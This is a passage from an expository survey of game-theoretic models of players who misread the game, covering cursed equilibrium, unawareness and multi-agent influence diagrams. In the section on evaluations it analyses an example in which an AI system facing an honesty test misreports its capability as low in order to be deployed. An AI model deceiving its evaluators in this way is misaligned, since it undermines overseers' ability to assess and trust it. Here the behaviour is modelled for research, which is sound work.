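Cohen and Li's theory, sequential cursed equilibrium, applies more widely. If a previous owner's carelessness made the car a lemon, a player's move determined its quality, not chance. Ordinary cursed equilibrium then predicts no mistake, because it only covers players who neglect what chance has determined. Fong and colleagues' theory doesn't apply either, because the buyer can't see the owner's move. Sequential cursed equilibrium makes the same prediction whether chance or the owner determined the car's condition.

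Cohen and Li's players can see a move and still be wrong about the moves that follow it. Fong and colleagues analyse a crisis game in which country 1 is strong or weak with equal probability, and only country 1 knows which. If country 1 does nothing, both countries get 0. If it threatens country 2 and country 2 concedes, country 1 gets 1 and country 2 gets −1. If country 2 escalates instead, a strong country 1 attacks, for payoffs of 2 and −2, and a weak one backs down, for payoffs of −1 and 1.

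In the sequential equilibrium, a weak country 1 bluffs half the time. With full neglect in Fong and colleagues' sense, country 2 learns nothing from a threat and expects either type to attack half the time. It also believes it would get a payoff of 2 if a weak opponent attacked. Country 2 therefore expects a payoff of 0.5 from escalating, so it always escalates, and a weak country 1 never bluffs.

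With full neglect in Cohen and Li's sense, country 2 draws the right conclusion from the threat but overlooks that only strong countries attack afterwards. This still makes escalation look better than it is, and a weak country 1 bluffs only about 19% of the time.

### Experiments on seeing and imagining

A 2014 experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa separates observed from hypothetical events unusually cleanly. A computer draws a red or blue ball, and three voters then vote on its colour. Two are computer programs whose votes depend on the ball's colour. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with some known probability and red otherwise. The third voter is a participant, who knows these rules and the proportion of red balls but can't see the ball. She earns $2 if the majority is right.

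Her vote matters only if the programs disagree, which can happen only when the ball is blue. She should therefore always vote blue, even if nine balls out of ten are red. When everyone voted simultaneously, 22% of participants consistently voted blue. When participants saw the other votes first, 76% voted blue whenever the programs disagreed. Standard equilibrium predicts no mistake in either condition, and ordinary cursed equilibrium predicts the same mistake in both. Cohen and Li show that their theory predicts the mistake only when everyone votes simultaneously.

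Since the programs' strategies were public, participants had no reason to misjudge what the other voters would do. They struggled to think through an event that hadn't happened yet. Experience helped somewhat, and after 40 rounds with detailed feedback, half the participants voted correctly in the simultaneous condition. But participants who had learned from seeing the votes didn't carry that learning over to simultaneous voting. When they switched after 90 rounds of sequential voting, the share who voted correctly fell by about 54 percentage points.

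Kathleen Ngangoué and Georg Weizsäcker found a similar pattern in a 2021 trading experiment. A first trader buys or sells an asset of uncertain value, which moves the price up or down. A second trader has some private information and should also learn from the new price, because it reflects whether the first trader thought the asset was worth buying. Some participants saw this price before deciding, while others had to name in advance the highest price at which they would buy. Among trades where ignoring the information in the price leads to a different choice, 19% were consistent with ignoring it when participants saw the price first, and 37% when they had to decide in advance.

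In Johannes Moser's 2019 auction experiment, two bidders each see a number from 0 to 10 or from 50 to 60, and the object is worth the sum of their numbers to both. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Bidders learn only whether they bid more than their opponent, and can then change their bids. Someone with the number 10 who ignores what the other's bid reveals should bid 40, which is 10 plus the average number, 30. If she learns that the other bid was at least as high, Cohen and Li's theory predicts that she will realise the other number is probably large and raise her bid to about 61. In standard and in cursed equilibrium, she wouldn't change it. In the experiment, bidders who learned that they hadn't bid more than their opponent raised between 79% and 83% of their bids, depending on the number they held. Those who had bid more lowered between 42% and 90% of theirs. Participants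 got no feedback on results, though, so the experiment is better evidence about reasoning than about equilibrium.

These experiments favour Cohen and Li's theory over Fong and colleagues' on the point where the two disagree most clearly, the effect of timing. Fong and colleagues' cursed sequential equilibrium predicts that timing has no effect in the voting and trading games. However, the experiments predate both theories and were designed to answer other questions. Fong and colleagues hope their examples, including the crisis game, will help researchers design experiments that test the two theories against each other.

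The fit is also far from perfect. With full neglect, Cohen and Li's theory predicts that nobody reasons correctly in the simultaneous vote and that everybody does in the sequential one. If some people are cursed and others are not, that would explain the 22% who reasoned correctly in the simultaneous vote, but not the 24% who still failed after seeing the votes. Nor does the theory explain the effect of feedback, since it doesn't allow people to apply what they learn about one hypothetical event to a similar one. Cohen and Li concede that a Groucho who had just resigned from one club would probably think twice about applying to a second. They also cite later work by Esponda and Vespa in which people chose better when the instructions directed their attention to the cases where their choice mattered. The theory predicts no such improvement, because the game tree was the same.

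### Can the mistake survive competition?

If people who reason this way earn less than others, the mistake may die out as people imitate those who do better. That would probably happen in the car sale. The seller's choice doesn't depend on how the buyer reasons, so the only effect of the buyer's error is that she buys lemons for $1,000 each.

The centipede game is different, because the mistake changes how others treat the player who makes it. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*, by Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober, includes an analysis of this game, so its conclusions extend to play with several moves. In the paper, people with different models of the game meet in pairs, know which kind of opponent they face, and form beliefs from data on such matches. A model spreads if those who hold it earn more. He and Libgober find that analogy-based reasoning can invade a population of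 people with correct models, and the two can then coexist.

The short centipede game shows why. Suppose that people play each role half the time, and that play continues as long as some equilibrium allows. Two people with correct models stop at move 1 and get 1 each. Two analogy reasoners reach move 4 and get 2 or 6, which is 4 on average. When the two kinds meet, the person with the correct model exploits the other. He waits until move 4 and gets 6 when he is player 2, and he stops at move 3 when he is player 1, so both get 3. In the second case, the analogy reasoner still continues at move 2 because she thinks her opponent continues half the time. She therefore values continuing at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5, while stopping would give her 4.

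| Average payoff of | Against a correct model | Against an analogy reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a correct model | 1 | 4.5 |
| An analogy reasoner | 2.5 | 4 |

When analogy reasoners are rare in a population of players with correct models, they get about 2.5 each while everyone else gets about 1, so their share of the population grows. Once they are common, players with correct models do better than they do by exploiting them. Both types get 3.625 when three quarters of the population are analogy reasoners. This balance would be different with other payoffs, and in He and Libgober's analysis the shares also depend on the details of the game.

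The same paper shows that people with certain wrong models do badly while they are rare but well once they are common. This happens because they learn from their own matches, and playing each other may lead them to more profitable beliefs than playing people who don't share their model.

### Who decides what the player overlooks?

All three theories take the player's error as given, which is a serious objection to analogy-based expectations in particular. In the centipede game, if the analyst gives every move of both players its own class, the theory predicts only that player 1 stops at once. If the analyst groups each player's moves together, it can also explain play that reaches move 4. The theory therefore explains very little if the analyst chooses the classes after seeing what people did.

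Jehiel and Weber (2025), in *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, reply by deriving the classes. Their players face many games but can keep track of only a fixed number of classes, so they group the games in the way that best predicts their opponents' behaviour. The grouping affects how they play, which in turn affects which grouping predicts best, so an equilibrium has to determine both together. Sometimes several groupings each lead to behaviour that confirms them, and different players can then settle on different views of the same environment. In other cases, every grouping leads to behaviour that makes another one predict better, so in every equilibrium players use a mixture of groupings.

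This removes much of the analyst's freedom, but someone still has to choose the number of classes. Jehiel and Weber also group one-shot games rather than moves within a game tree. In a game tree, the player's own choices determine which of the opponent's moves she observes. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, extends the definition to multi-stage games with private information and discusses how to derive the classes as a next step for research.

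In Cohen and Li's theory, the analyst doesn't have to choose classes, because the game tree determines the coarse sets. But the theory depends on how moves are labeled, so renaming player 2's options can change what player 1 does. In both their theory and Fong and colleagues', the analyst still has to estimate the degree of neglect, χ. The tree can also determine what a player overlooks only if it is the tree she has in mind. None of the three theories covers a player who has never heard of checks or thinks they don't work, even if she interprets other players' moves perfectly.

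## Players who do not know all the possible moves

A player who has never heard of checking has a game tree that lacks the branches where someone checks. Economists call this unawareness, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes as a lack of conception, not of information. The player doesn't wonder whether player 2 will check, because he has never thought of that move.

Someone who gives a check probability zero would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 if player 2 doesn't check, but someone who has never heard of checks has no use for that ticket or for one that pays if player 2 checks. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper turns this difference into a test, under which a person is unaware of an event if and only if she treats both the event and its negation as irrelevant when she chooses. Offering her the tickets wouldn't work as a test, because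 it would tell her about checks. Schipper also shows that a model that gives zero probability to parts of a larger set of possibilities can reproduce an unaware person's choices. An observer may therefore be unable to tell unawareness from zero probability until the unknown move occurs.

The usual model of knowledge can't represent unawareness. It lists the possible states of the world, and a player knows whatever is true in every state she considers possible. Three requirements for unawareness seem harmless, but the model can't satisfy all of them if a player is unaware of anything. First, if she is unaware of something, she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. Second, she never knows that she is unaware of that particular thing. Third, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

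Eddie Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that no one can be unaware of anything in a standard state-space model, where a player knows whatever is true in every state. A player who is unaware of checks never knows that she is unaware of them. Her not knowing this is true in every state, so the model implies that she knows she doesn't know it. But if she is unaware of her own unawareness, she can't know that she doesn't know it. Theorists therefore give each view of the world its own set of states, or its own game tree.

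### A separate tree for each view of the game

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, represent a game by a collection of trees. One is the true game. The others are games that some player takes to be the true one, or that some player thinks another player has in mind, and so on. Wherever a player moves in any of these trees, a map F specifies what she believes:

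F(Γ, h) = (Γ′, I)

means that the player who moves after history h in tree Γ thinks that the game is Γ′ and that she is at information set I in it. She can't attribute to anyone else a move she is unaware of herself, and she never forgets a move she has known. A tree can also contain extra chance moves, which represent uncertainty about what other players are aware of.

Since nobody can plan for moves she has never thought of, Halpern and Rêgo give each player a separate "local" strategy for every tree that she might take to be the game, and treat these versions of her as different players. A list σ of local strategies is a generalized Nash equilibrium if

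EU(i, Γ′; σ) ≥ EU(i, Γ′; σ with i's local strategy for Γ′ changed in any way)

for every player i and every tree Γ′ that i takes to be the game at some point. EU is i's expected payoff in Γ′, which may differ from what she really gets.

In their example, A can stop, which gives both players 1, or pass. If she passes, B can go left, which gives her 0 and him 2, or right, which gives her 2 and him 3. Both know all these moves, but A thinks that with probability p B has never thought of going right. This takes three trees. In the tree A has in mind, chance first determines whether B is aware of Right. The tree of an unaware B contains only Stop, Pass and Left, and he assumes that A sees the game the same way. The third is the true game, which an aware B has in mind. One then works out what each version of the players does:

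| Version | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| B, if unaware of Right | Left | He knows no other move |
| A, as an unaware B imagines her | Stop | 1 is more than 0 |
| B, if aware of Right | Right | 3 is more than 2 |
| The real A | Pass if p < 1/2, Stop if p > 1/2 | Passing is worth 2(1 − p), stopping is worth 1 |

If p is below 1/2, A passes, the real B goes right, and they get 2 and 3 respectively. If p is above 1/2, A stops and they get 1 each, although both know the moves that would make them better off. In the delegation game, player 1 would likewise keep the job if he thought there was more than a 37.5% chance that player 2 had never heard of checks.

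For every value of p, there is another generalized Nash equilibrium in which an aware B also plans to go left, so A stops. This plan does not reduce B's payoff, because A never passes. In ordinary games, subgame perfection rules out such threats. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that unawareness undermines one defence of them, which is to imagine that players program a computer to play for them and then leave. A player who discovers a new move has to rewrite her program, and she can then drop the threat.

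### Trembles across trees

In Rêgo and Halpern's generalized sequential equilibrium, each version of a player chooses optimally at every information set where she might move, and her beliefs cover only the nodes of the game tree she has in mind. An aware B must then go right, which rules out the second equilibrium.

Showing that such an equilibrium always exists is harder. For generalized Nash equilibrium, Halpern and Rêgo combine all the trees into one ordinary game. Chance first picks a tree, and each version of a player counts as a separate player. She gets her usual payoff if chance picked the tree she believes in, and zero otherwise. The Nash equilibria of this combined game correspond exactly to the generalized Nash equilibria of the original.

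The correspondence does not hold for sequential equilibrium. Rêgo and Halpern show this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. A moves first and can also escape, which ends the game and gives her 5. B knows about this option and thinks everyone does, but A suspects he may not know about it. A escapes, so B never gets to move.

If B had A's tree in mind, his information set in the combined game would contain nodes from the true tree, A's tree and his own. Ordinary trembles would make all of them possible, and in the limit he may be certain that he is in A's tree. His payoff there is zero whatever he does, so cooperating would be as good as defecting. But B doesn't have A's tree in mind, and in the game he believes he is playing, he would always defect.

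Rêgo and Halpern fix this by specifying which nodes in each information set the player considers possible and applying Bayes' rule only to those. They call the result a conditional sequential equilibrium and prove that one exists in the combined game, so every game with awareness has a generalized sequential equilibrium. The change adds no new behaviour to the combined game, because the same strategies also form an ordinary sequential equilibrium with some other beliefs.

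The solution still treats unexpected moves as mistakes. If A passes in the first example, an unaware B sees her give up a sure payoff of 1 for what he believes is 0. He might suspect that he doesn't know all the moves, but in the theory he keeps his game tree and assumes that she made a mistake. Rêgo and Halpern include changes in awareness in the description of the game, so the analyst decides in advance what each player will learn from each event.

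Mistakes about what others are aware of can leave both players worse off. In another of their examples, player 1 wrongly thinks that player 2 is unaware of one of his moves. He makes that move because it is the best reply to what an unaware opponent would do. She anticipates this and does something else, and they get −10 and −1. If she could have shown him that she knew about the move, he would have chosen another one and both would have got 1. With a different payoff for her, she would prefer that he underestimate her.

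The predictions of generalized Nash equilibrium depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about players' views of the game. Rêgo and Halpern prove that in a one-shot game, players can play any combination of rationalizable actions in a generalized Nash equilibrium, given suitable views. Without independent evidence about those views, the equilibrium concept rules out little that ordinary rationalizability allows.

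### When playing the game reveals a move

Rêgo and Halpern concede that learning need not end at their equilibria, because playing the game can make players aware of new moves and so change the game. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) starts from this problem.

His main example also involves delegation, and adding an option to the delegation game reproduces it. Suppose player 2 can sell the job to someone who never finishes it, which gives her 3 and player 1 nothing. Player 1 has never thought of this, though he would notice if it happened. He expects her to check, because in his tree that gives her 2.6 instead of 2. He therefore delegates, expecting 3.6, and she sells the job. By the next round he knows about sales, expects another one, and keeps the job.

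Generalized sequential equilibrium predicts (Delegate, Sell) for the first round, but play can't settle there. Schipper therefore adds to self-confirming equilibrium the condition that players must not become aware of anything new along the path of play.

Such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose keeping the job is worth only 1.5 to player 1. As far as he knows, delegating brings him at least 2 on average, so he delegates whatever he expects player 2 to do. She then sells the job, and his view of the game changes. If keeping the job is worth the usual 3, there is a self-confirming equilibrium in which he expects her to skip the check, keeps the job and never learns that she could sell it. But he has to expect her to act against what he believes are her interests.

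Schipper's solution is a discovery process, a sequence of games in which players use extensive-form rationalizable strategies. Roughly, this means that they explain each other's moves as rational for as long as they can. After each game, each player's view expands to the smallest tree in the collection that contains everything she knew before and everything she has just seen. The true tree and the payoffs stay the same.

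Players never become less aware, and a finite game has only finitely many moves to discover. The process must therefore reach a game in which play reveals nothing new, which Schipper calls a self-confirming game. He proves that every finite game with unawareness has some process of this kind that leads to a self-confirming game with a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies. In the delegation game with sales, the process takes one step, whether keeping the job is worth 1.5 or 3. Player 1 delegates once, loses the job's value, and keeps every job after that.

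Schipper assumes that players care only about the current game. This matters here because player 2 loses all her future jobs by selling the first. If player 1 kept delegating as long as he did not know that she could sell, she could get 2.6 in every round by checking, instead of 3 once by selling. She would prefer to check if a payoff in the next round were worth more than about 13% of the same payoff now, and player 1 would then never discover that she could sell.

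Discovery also depends on what players see. If player 1 learns only that a job has failed, he can attribute the failure to bad luck. If he is unsure of the success rates, a run of failures will convince him that delegated jobs rarely succeed. He will then stop delegating and never learn why those jobs failed.

Players may still not be aware of everything when the process has ended. Schipper's second example shows this, and the delegation game has a similar case. Suppose that after a checked job, player 1 can offer player 2 a joint project that leaves each of them with 5 in total. Player 2 has never thought of this, so she sells the first job. Player 1 discovers the sale and keeps later jobs, so she never finds out about the project. They get 3 and 0 forever, and he has no way within the game to tell her about the project.

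If she had checked the first job by mistake, he would have offered the project, and she would have kept checking. They would have received 5 each, and he would never have learned that she could sell. Early mistakes can therefore determine both which game the players end up in and how they play it.

Sometimes a player reveals a move on purpose. In another of Schipper's examples, two players play a game twice. They want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Player 1 can opt out for a payoff of 2, but player 2 doesn't know this. If she did, she could infer when he stayed in that he was aiming for the outcome he prefers. He therefore opts out in the first round to show her the option exists. In the second round he stays in, she infers his aim, and he gets his preferred outcome.

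### What to expect from an unknown move

The main objection to these theories is that they don't determine what a player should expect from moves she can't describe. In the models so far, each player is certain that her tree is complete, even after being wrong about this several times.

Halpern and Rêgo let players be aware of their own unawareness. A player who suspects that an opponent has some unknown option adds a "virtual move" to her tree, with payoffs that express her guess about what would follow. They compare this to a chess program, which searches a limited number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. For example, a country that can't imagine its enemy's new weapon may still suspect that there is one and offer peace. Generalized Nash equilibria still exist in games with virtual moves.

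However, the result depends on the guess. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will do "something else" with probability q and will otherwise check. If player 1 expects to get nothing from the unknown move, he delegates only if q is below 1/6, but if he expects to get 2 from it, he delegates as long as q is below 3/8. Schipper, who uses similar imaginary moves, admits that he has no theory of how players should evaluate them.

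Such guesses can also affect what players discover. Schipper describes two players with identical payoffs, one of whom can end the game immediately for 4 each. If he continues, he can choose an option that seems to guarantee 3 but could also give his partner a move he has never thought of. He sees no reason to give up 4 for 3, so he ends the game and never learns about her move. But if he suspects there is "something" there and values it highly enough, he continues and finds out what it is.

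In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the agent can't predict what might surprise her, but she assigns each action a probability of producing a surprise and revises these probabilities with experience. This requires her to imagine less than a virtual move does, but she can't tell from the probability of a surprise whether it will be a pleasant one.

A discovery raises a further question, because the player has to fit the new move into her old beliefs. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 called reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as

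π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F),

where E and F are events the player already knew about, and π₀ and π₁ are her probabilities before and after the discovery. If player 1 thought a check three times as likely as a skipped check, he should still think so after learning about sales. The rule doesn't determine the probability of a sale. *Unforeseen Evidence* also argues that the mere existence of a new concept can be evidence about familiar events, and generalises the rule to allow for this.

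Games give a more specific reason to doubt the rule. Suppose three quarters of the people in player 2's role choose the move with the highest payoff, and the rest always skip out of habit. Before player 1 learns that player 2 can sell, he expects three checks for every skip. Once he learns this, he should expect the first group to sell and nobody to check. The new move changes what is best for player 2, so the relative probabilities of her old moves should change too.

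Even this calculation assumes that player 1 knows what a sale is worth to her. Schipper's players likewise understand the possible payoffs of a new move as soon as they discover it, and know their own payoff by the end of the game. He acknowledges that this isn't always realistic, since Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, didn't realise that X-rays were harmful when he discovered them.

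## Players who disagree about which game they are in

Players who all know the same moves can still disagree about what each player observes, what the others want, or what causes what. To analyse such a disagreement, one has to specify the true game, the game each player thinks she is in, the game she thinks the others think they are in, and so on. Game trees become unwieldy with so many layers, so some computer scientists use causal diagrams instead.

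### Games as diagrams

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams in the early 2000s. These diagrams have three kinds of variable. Chance variables have given probabilities that depend on their direct causes. Decision variables belong to players and have no probabilities until the players choose. Utility variables are the players' payoffs. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the player sees that variable before she chooses. A policy gives the probability of each action for everything a player might see, and Nash equilibrium has its usual meaning.

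The diagram of the delegation game contains player 1's decision, player 2's decision, success and the two payoffs. An arrow runs from player 1's decision to player 2's because she sees whether a job has arrived. The diagram includes her decision even when he keeps the job and her decision affects nothing. A game tree can omit the decision in such cases, but it needs separate branches for every combination of earlier events and can be exponentially larger than the diagram.

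*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defines subgames by asking what a player needs to know to choose well. One decision is strategically relevant to another if the best policy for the second can depend on the policy for the first. Player 2's decision is relevant to player 1's, because delegating is worthwhile for him only if she is likely enough to check. His decision isn't relevant to hers, because once a job has arrived, the best way to treat it doesn't depend on how often he delegates.

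The arrows alone are enough to test whether decision A is relevant to decision B. We add an imaginary variable, with an arrow into A, that represents the policy used at A. Suppose we know the action at B and everything the player sees before choosing it. If learning the imaginary variable's value could still give us information about the payoffs that B affects, A is relevant to B. The same test works for chance variables.

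A set of variables forms a subgame if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains every variable that is relevant to a decision in the set.
2. It contains every variable on a directed path between two of its members.

The variables outside the set take fixed values, and each combination of values gives a separate subgame. A list of policies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that play could reach under some policies. In the delegation game, player 2's decision and its consequences form a subgame, as they do in the tree.

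In other games, the diagram has subgames that the tree lacks. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worker who is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether she has a degree, but not whether she is hard-working, and decides whether to hire her. Getting the job raises her payoff by 5, and going to university lowers it by 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. In one version, the firm cares only about the degree. Suppose it gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring a non-graduate and loses 1 by rejecting a graduate.

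In one Nash equilibrium, the firm hires nobody, so nobody goes to university. The firm would get 3 by hiring a graduate and −1 by refusing, but subgame perfection doesn't exclude this equilibrium in the tree. The firm's information set for graduates contains one node for each type of worker, so no subgame can start there. In the diagram, no arrow leads from the worker's type to the firm's payoff. Once the firm knows whether the worker has a degree, neither her type nor her policy matters to it, so its decision and payoff form a subgame. Subgame perfection therefore requires the firm to hire graduates, and both types go to university, for payoffs of 4 and 3.

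The definition of a subgame in a tree misses this because it doesn't depend on payoffs. Sequential equilibrium captures it, because hiring a graduate is best whatever the firm believes about her type. The diagram gives the same answer without needing beliefs. But the diagram doesn't help in the delegation game where the job's difficulty, easy or hard, is hidden. Player 2's best choice depends on which job player 1 tends to delegate, so each decision is relevant to the other and neither forms a subgame alone.

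A subgame in a diagram can also leave out later moves. In an example from the 2021 paper, one can find the first player's best choice without knowing what the second will do afterwards. The diagram of that game has four proper subgames, while its tree has none. Every subgame in a tree has a counterpart in the diagram, so an equilibrium that is subgame perfect in the diagram is also subgame perfect in the tree, but the reverse is not always true. A subgame perfect equilibrium always exists if no player's own decisions are relevant to one another in a circle, which is a weaker condition than perfect recall.

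These extra subgames help only players who have the right diagram. If the worker wrongly thinks the firm cares about her type, her diagram has an additional arrow and the firm's decision no longer forms a subgame. Subgame perfection then lets her expect the firm to turn graduates away.

### Beliefs about diagrams

Game theorists distinguish imperfect information, which is uncertainty about what has happened in the game, from incomplete information, which *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes as uncertainty about the structure of the game. In the 1960s, John Harsanyi showed how to turn incomplete information into imperfect information. In his approach, chance draws a "type" for each player, which determines what she knows and wants, and all players agree on the probabilities of this draw, called the common prior. With a common prior, two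 players can have different beliefs only if they have observed different things.

Foxabbott and colleagues do not assume a common prior. Their model is a collection of subjective diagrams, one of which is true. Each subjective diagram S consists of an influence diagram and, for each player i, a probability distribution P_i^S over the collection. If S is the true diagram, P_i^S describes what player i believes. Since every diagram player i considers possible also specifies everyone's beliefs, a small collection can describe infinitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs. The only condition is that players know their own beliefs.

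Their evaluation example needs only two diagrams. In it, an AI system mistakes a test of its honesty for a test of its capability and doesn't realise that the human can see how capable it is.

| Diagram | What the human believes | What the system believes |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty test, capability visible (true) | Honesty test | Capability test |
| Capability test, capability hidden | Capability test | Capability test |

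The human knows about the system's mistake, while the system thinks that everyone agrees with it. A common prior p would have to satisfy

p(S′) = Σ P_i^S(S′) p(S)

for every player i and every diagram S′, where the sum runs over all diagrams S. The system gives the honesty test probability zero in both diagrams, so p would have to do the same. But the human is certain of the honesty test, and nobody can become certain of something by updating from probability zero. There is no common prior in the delegation game either if player 1 wrongly assumes that player 2 knows what a check is worth. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, according to which beliefs that fit a common prior have measure zero among all possible beliefs.

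A policy specifies what a player does after every observation she could make in any diagram, including diagrams she considers impossible. Her expected payoff is an average over the diagrams, weighted by her own beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy maximises her own expected payoff given the others' policies.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such a collection of diagrams can be translated into a collection of extensive-form games with the same beliefs, and back. The translation preserves each player's subjective expected payoff, so it also preserves Nash equilibria. It starts when players already have their beliefs, because without a common prior there is no earlier lottery to produce them. A Nash equilibrium exists if the collection and the sets of actions are finite and players have perfect recall.

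### The evaluation

The probabilities and payoffs are the same as before. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. She gains 1 by deploying an honest system and loses 5 by deploying a dishonest one. The system thinks she will deploy it exactly when it reports low capability, so it always reports low capability.

| System's policy | Payoff it expects | Payoff it gets | Human's payoff |
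|---|---|---|---|
| Always report low | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Tell the truth | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

If the system always reports low, the human detects the false report whenever the capability is high and refuses to deploy the system. Its average payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. If it told the truth, the human would always deploy it. But the system expects that telling the truth would prevent deployment whenever its capability is high, so it wrongly ranks always reporting low above telling the truth.

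This is a plausible prediction, but Nash equilibrium doesn't single it out. As in the delegation game, Nash equilibrium puts no limits on what an imagined opponent does, so it allows the human to plan to toss a coin in the situation where she sees only the report. If the system expects a coin toss, every report gives it an expected payoff of 0, so every reporting policy is a best response. Telling the truth is then part of one Nash equilibrium, and always lying is part of another, in which the system gets −1.

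Foxabbott and colleagues object that the system has no reason to expect her to toss a coin, because it believes she knows that this is a capability test. For example, if the report is uninformative, deploying is worth 0.4 to her, so she should deploy.

However, the same paper also defines a stricter concept, a Bayesian equilibrium for extensive-form games, which excludes the coin toss. It requires a best response in every state of the world, including those that exist only in someone's mind, so the imagined human has to respond optimally too.

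But several equilibria remain. In one, the system always reports high capability, and the imagined human deploys after a high report and refuses after a low one. Since she learns nothing from a high report, deploying is worth 0.4 to her. Her plan to refuse after a low report doesn't affect her payoff, because no low report ever comes. In reality, the system's capability is low nine times out of ten, so the real human usually sees that the system is lying, and the system gets −0.8.

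### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues' replacement for Nash equilibrium solves a finite number of levels of belief from the innermost outwards. At the innermost level, a player attributes a fixed policy to everyone else, so she faces an ordinary decision problem. The steps are these:

1. Find the best policy for each player at the innermost level. Solve her last decisions first, averaging over the diagrams she considers possible, and then work back to her earlier ones.
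2. Replace her beliefs with this policy, which removes one level.
3. Repeat until every player in the true diagram has a policy.

Foxabbott and colleagues assume that the system thinks the human expects it to tell the truth. The evaluation takes three rounds. In the first, the imagined human's best response is to deploy the system only if it reports low capability. In the second, the system's best response is to always report low capability. In the third, the real human, who knows the system will do this, checks its capability and deploys it only if the report is true.

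The method also excludes empty threats, because each step works backwards from the last decision. Foxabbott and colleagues overstate the result when they say that it guarantees common knowledge of rationality. The imagined human expects the system to tell the truth even though, given her own response, it would gain by lying whenever its capability is high. So the system doesn't think that she regards it as rational. The players reason about each other's rationality for only a few levels, and the innermost policy is an assumption.

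Other assumptions about that policy give very different results:

| What the imagined human expects | She deploys after | System reports | System's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | A low report | Always low | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The opposite of the truth | A high report | Always high | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Random reports | Either report | Anything | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The second row gives the same prediction as the odd Bayesian equilibrium above, so the choice of innermost policy strongly affects which equilibrium is selected. Telling the truth is a natural starting point for reports, but it is less clear what the starting point should be for, say, delegating a job.

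The method also requires "open-mindedness", which means that anything a player might observe must be possible in at least one diagram to which she gives positive probability. This excludes a player who has never heard of checks and then receives a report of one, but it doesn't exclude every surprise. Suppose player 2 believes that player 1 follows a fixed policy of keeping every job. Her diagram still lists delegation among his possible actions, so she counts as open-minded. But if a job arrives, she has to calculate her expected payoff given an event of probability zero, and the method doesn't specify how.

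Even when nothing happens that the player had ruled out, the published formula for the best response weights each diagram by the probability she gave it at the start. Suppose player 2 considers two diagrams equally likely. In one, checks raise the chance of success by 0.4 and player 1 delegates with probability 0.9. In the other, checks do nothing and he delegates with probability 0.05. When a job arrives, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first diagram to about 0.95, so she expects checking to raise the chance of success by 0.38, which is enough for her to check. With the original weights, she expects a rise of only 0.2 and skips the check. If we combine the two diagrams into one, with a chance variable for whether checks work, the formula gives the Bayesian answer. Since both versions describe the same uncertainty, the formula should presumably use updated weights.

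There is also no rule for correcting beliefs after play. The system's beliefs are given, whereas Spiegler's players fit their wrong diagrams to data. The system expects the human to deploy it after every low report, so its model excludes a refusal. Over many evaluations, it would find that she refuses a tenth of the time, and only when its capability is high. It could infer that she sees its capability, but only if it considered a diagram with an arrow from capability to her decision.

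### Learning how far an opponent reasons

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer 2014, first published in 2008) describes an older framework that can draw on data. It connects several influence diagrams, called blocks, into a network. Each block is a mental model that a player may use to make a decision. Additional variables give the probability that one player assigns to another using a particular block. At the bottom of the network there may be an "automaton" that follows a fixed policy, but the network may also contain a cycle, in which each player models the other and no bottom level is needed.

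Foxabbott and colleagues say this framework assumes a common prior, but Gal and Pfeffer explicitly relax that assumption. In one of their examples, a baseball manager believes a runner on the other team is slow, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the opposing manager believes he is fast. In fact, the opposing manager also knows the runner is slow.

The equilibrium specifies a best response for every decision in every block, so players inside someone's mental model can't plan to randomize for no reason. It also specifies what each player will actually do, which may differ from the best response. In the delegation game, for example, player 2's best response to a job is to check it, but she may sometimes skip the check out of habit, and player 1 can allow for that. In recursive best response, by contrast, only the policies fixed at the start can depart from what is best for the player.

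Gal and Pfeffer tested their approach on repeated rock-paper-scissors. Their program modeled an opponent who might play the equilibrium strategy, follow a prediction based on past moves, or try to outguess someone who expected this, at either of two depths. It needed no further levels because, with three possible moves, deeper reasoning leads back to the same choices. The program estimated the opponent's kind of reasoning from their play and chose its own moves in response.

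The program played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten leading programs from a competition and won them all. It used only the last four rounds of play, while the researchers let the others use the last 100. They also stopped the competition winner from reverting to the equilibrium strategy when it was losing. The result shows that a player can estimate the depth of an opponent's reasoning instead of assuming it, at least over thousands of rounds of a simple game whose rules both sides know. A system that faces a single evaluation doesn't have thousands of earlier rounds on which to base that estimate.

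### Rationalizability without a common prior

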